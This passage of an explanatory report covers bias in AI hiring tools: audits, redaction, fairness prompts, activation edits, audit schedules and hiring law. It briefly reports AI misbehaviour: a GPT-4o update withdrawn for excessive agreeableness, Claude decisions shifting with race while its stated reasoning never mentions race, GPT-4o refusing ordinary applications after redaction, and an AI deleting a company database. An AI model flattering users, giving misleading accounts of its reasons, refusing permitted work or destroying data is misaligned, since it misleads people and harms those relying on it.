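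However, Chen and Xiao found almost no effect on the models' scores. Any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100, so a model that can infer someone's background doesn't necessarily act on it. They also showed how an audit can produce a false gap. When they made models choose between two résumés, one comparison gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. The gap vanished when they allowed ties, and seven of the nine models then declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs. Tan and colleagues also allowed ties, so forced choices can't explain their result. The two studies differed in country, clues and models, so an employer can't assume either result applies to its own applicants.

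An employer can at least test its own redaction. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) describes a method for German résumés that uses a simple statistical classifier to predict gender and ethnicity from the remaining wording. If the classifier does better than chance, the redacted text still reveals information about these traits. Even if it doesn't, a language model may still detect subtler clues.

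### Asking the model to be fair

An instruction takes less work than redaction and can be used with any commercial model. In the Japanese study, the researchers told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The advantage of female names fell only from 0.162 to 0.137 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The advantage shrank by about a quarter in GPT-4o but grew in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

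In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four wordings of a fairness instruction. In a simple test, all four open-weight models showed racial gaps of less than about 2 percentage points in interview rates. When the researchers added a company's name, location and culture description, taken from Meta's public careers page, the gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates under the same instructions. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A fairness instruction that works in a short test prompt may therefore fail in the finished product.

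Asking models for reasons doesn't reliably reduce bias either. When Tan and colleagues requested a short explanation before each verdict, the average gap between the best- and worst-placed groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points, though some models improved. Explanations are also a poor way to detect bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

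### Changing the model

A developer who trains a model further to remove a bias may push it past neutral. If the training rewards favourable answers about a group that the old model treated badly, it will keep rewarding them after the gap reaches zero. A safer method would penalise any difference between matched candidates, whichever group it favours. The change in the direction of bias between GPT-3.5-turbo and later models may be an example of overcorrection, and Castleman and colleagues interpret their own results as a sign of "over-alignment". However, neither finding comes from comparing one model before and after such training.

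Karvonen and Marks edited the model's internal activations instead of retraining it:

1. They ran the model on texts that differed in race or gender and averaged its activations for each group.
2. The difference between the averages gave a direction that represents race or gender inside the model.
3. While the model read a real application, they set its position along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

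For example, if White names averaged 3 along this direction and Black names averaged 1, every applicant's value would be set to 2. The model could then no longer use that difference, regardless of the prompt.

The edit usually reduced gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the clue was a college, such as the historically Black Howard University, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. The edit lowered scores on the MMLU knowledge test by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

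This is the strongest result among the remedies here that address more than the name, but the experiments covered only Black and White candidates and two genders. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so an employer that rents a commercial model has to rely on the developer to apply it.

### Scores, pass marks and ties

Structured scoring breaks the decision into smaller judgements. The model marks each required qualification as present, absent or unclear, and ordinary software applies the employer's rule. This gives a name less chance to influence an overall impression, but the model still has to read the application correctly. When Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications from résumés, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the removals and MiniMax-M3 only 26%. Their main test of surnames used overall scores, so it is unclear how much structured scoring would reduce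 a gap between groups.

A small difference in scores changes the outcome only for people close to the pass mark. An employer can therefore send everyone within two or three points of the mark to a human reviewer. The reviewer should not see the score, because reviewers in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues largely followed biased recommendations.

Separate pass marks for each group could cancel a measured bias, but the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests. The separate marks would also worsen the bias if a new model were biased in the opposite direction.

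If two candidates are equally qualified, the tool should be able to report a tie so the employer can draw lots. Castleman and colleagues found that models favoured particular groups mainly in such cases, so a lottery replaces the model's choice where bias is most likely.

### A schedule for repeated audits

An audit describes one combination of model, prompt and decision rule. The race gap in OpenAI's models changed direction between versions, and Karvonen and Marks produced large gaps by changing only the prompt. An employer therefore has to repeat the audit whenever any part of the combination changes. A workable schedule might look like this:

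| When | What to test | Amount | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch and after every change to the model, prompt, redaction or pass mark | Matched pairs by race, by sex and by both together | 5,000 pairs per comparison | A gap of 1 point |
| On the same occasions | Pairs in which one candidate is clearly better qualified | 400 pairs | A fall of 5 points in correct choices |
| Every month | Matched pairs, in case the supplier changed something without notice | 1,200 pairs per comparison | A gap of 1.4 points, followed by the full audit |
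| Every quarter | Pass rates of real applicants by group | All applicants | Any group below four-fifths of the highest rate |

The pairs should use the employer's own job advertisements and its complete production prompt. The second test can use Castleman and colleagues' method, which generates new résumés from current advertisements, so the model can't have seen the résumés in training. This test matters because a tool that chose at random would pass any audit of group averages.

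The number of pairs depends on how often the two decisions in a pair differ. If that share is d and the number of pairs is n, the 95% margin of error for a small gap is about

1.96 × √(d / n)

With GPT-3.5-turbo's share of 5.81% and 5,000 pairs, the margin is 0.67 points. There are three possible results:

- If the measured gap is 1 point or more, the employer should return to the previous version, or stop automatic rejections if there is none, until a remedy passes the same test.
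- If the gap is smaller but its range extends beyond 1 point, the employer should test another 5,000 pairs.
- If the whole range lies within 1 point of zero, the change can go ahead.

Under these rules, a tool with a true gap of 1 point would pass the first round about one time in 40, but about a third of perfectly neutral tools would need the second round. An erratic model needs more pairs from the start, about 13,000 if it is as inconsistent as Llama 3.1 8B, so it makes sense to estimate d from the first 500 pairs.

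The 1-point limit is a judgement about acceptable harm. It would be too lenient for a tool that passes only 5% of applicants, because 1 point would be a fifth of all callbacks.

### Reducing opaque influence

Warnings did not protect people from biased autocomplete suggestions, so developers need other remedies. There is much less evidence about these remedies than about hiring tools.

One option is to balance the suggestions. When Wilson and colleagues gave reviewers balanced recommendations, their choices were the same as without AI. The autocomplete studies measured opinion shifts against people who wrote alone, so they don't show whether balanced suggestions would leave opinions unchanged. Balance is also hard to define. Equal support for both sides may suit an essay on the death penalty, but it would mislead someone who asked whether vaccines cause autism.

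Developers can also change what they reward in training. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively agreeable, and said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. That year, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested an alternative in which evaluators rated advice only after seeing its simulated consequences, such as whether a recommended product had the feature the customer needed. Models trained on these delayed ratings helped people achieve their goals more often than models trained on immediate ones. But many political and moral opinions, unlike purchases, have no result that a user can check. A company could ask users weeks later whether a conversation had served them well, though many would not reply and some would still not know.

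Publishing a model's rules of behaviour lets outsiders test whether it follows them. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, included a rule that models should not try to change anyone's mind. An auditor could request help with 1,000 essays on divisive topics and count how often the suggestions favoured each side. This would show whether the model followed the rule, but only an experiment on people could show whether the rule protected their judgement.

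Access to usage data would let outsiders study real conversations instead of invented ones. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, so access to a chatbot's data under the Act depends on whether regulators classify it as one of these services. Researchers can't tell from logs alone what changed a user's mind, so access is most useful when it includes experiments. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave thousands of consenting users a chronological feed for three months. The feed changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Critics later pointed out that, during the study, Meta had temporarily altered the ordinary feed used for comparison. Researchers running a similar trial of a chatbot would need a record of every model update.

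### What the law requires

Most of the laws on systematic harms require tests, notices or a chance to challenge a decision. For erratic failures, the main duty is to report serious incidents.

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The audits measure only differences in outcomes by race and gender (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The law sets no minimum result that a tool must achieve, and a model can be updated several times between yearly audits.

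Many employers may also fall outside the law. It applies only if a tool's output is the sole or most important factor in a decision, or overrides other conclusions. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, companies largely decide for themselves whether they meet this test. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

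In December 2025, the state comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city had found one. The city has promised to adopt most of the recommended changes.

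The EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk, but its rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same new date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The rules will require developers to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep logs and allow human oversight. The amendment also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Auditors need such data because they can't compare real applicants by group without knowing which group each applicant belongs to.

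Colorado's 2024 AI law contained a general duty to prevent discrimination, but the replacement that the governor signed on 14 May 2026 does not (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)). The new duties begin on 1 January 2027, although in May 2026 a legal challenge by xAI could still have delayed them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

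The Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists notices to the people affected, an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision, and a right to request human review, but mentions no bias audit. The law itself, *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires developers to notify the organisations that use their systems of any update likely to affect the output materially, including changes to model parameters and default settings. An employer can repeat its audit after each notice.

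Illinois regulates the result more directly. Since 1 January 2026, it has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions (Cunningham and Witt (2026)).

Reporting duties for erratic failures apply mostly to extreme cases. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose safety and reporting duties on frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million starting in January 2027, according to GLACIS (2026). A deleted company database would probably not count as an incident under these laws, which were written for catastrophes. If the database contained Europeans' personal data, the company could have to report the loss as a data breach within 72 hours under the EU's General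 Data Protection Regulation.

The EU's AI Act partly covers both kinds of harm. Its definition of a serious incident in a high-risk system includes deaths, serious damage to property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Once the high-risk rules apply, discriminatory bias could therefore be reportable, though the reporting duty does little unless someone has run an audit to find the bias.

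### One model or several

An employer that sends every application to one model judges them all by the same standard. If many employers use that model, however, their errors are correlated and the same people may be turned away everywhere. Assigning applications at random among several models spreads those errors, but makes each applicant's result depend partly on which model they are assigned.

Mixing models averages their biases, which cancel only if they run in opposite directions. Six of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-5.1) favoured Black names at least slightly. An equal mix of the six would still favour them by about 1.1 points, so an employer would do better to use only GPT-5.4-mini, which had almost no gap. Tan and colleagues also found that their 18 models agreed moderately to strongly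 about which groups ranked highest. Mixing helps more when one model rejects an applicant for a reason the others don't share.

It also costs more to run. Three models need three full audits, or 15,000 pairs per comparison. The employer must also record which model handled each application, because applicants in Colorado will be able to request the system's name and version number. A single employer is probably better off using one well-audited model and a lottery for ties, which adds chance only where the employer has no good reason to prefer either candidate. A regulator concerned with the whole job market has more reason to want different employers to use different models.

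### Checking for the other kind of failure

A remedy for one kind of failure can make the other worse. The refusals that followed name redaction in GPT-4o are one example. Removing randomness can also increase a systematic bias. Suppose a borderline applicant passes in 55% of runs under a White name and 45% under a Black name. A majority vote over five runs changes these rates to 59.3% and 40.7%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 18.6. At temperature zero, the model would always pass the applicant under the White name and reject the same applicant under the Black name. For a strong applicant who passes in 95% and 93% of runs, voting shrinks the gap from 2 points to 0.2. The overall effect depends on how many applicants are borderline, and the employer has to measure it.

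| Change | Check afterwards |
|---|---|
| Redaction, a fairness instruction, further training, an internal edit or structured scoring | Run 300 ordinary applications and count refusals and unusable answers, then run 100 of them five times and count changed decisions |
| Voting, temperature zero, deferral or human confirmation | Repeat the full paired audit and compare how often each group's applications go to a person |
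| A new model or a mix of models | Both |

If all 300 applications produce usable answers, the rate of unusable answers is probably below 1%. GPT-4o's refusals would almost certainly have appeared within the first ten.

Comparing groups' deferral rates reveals a harm that pass rates can hide. If a tool sends 10% of one group's applications and 20% of another's to a human reviewer, both groups may end up with the same pass rate, but people in the second group are twice as likely to wait for a review.
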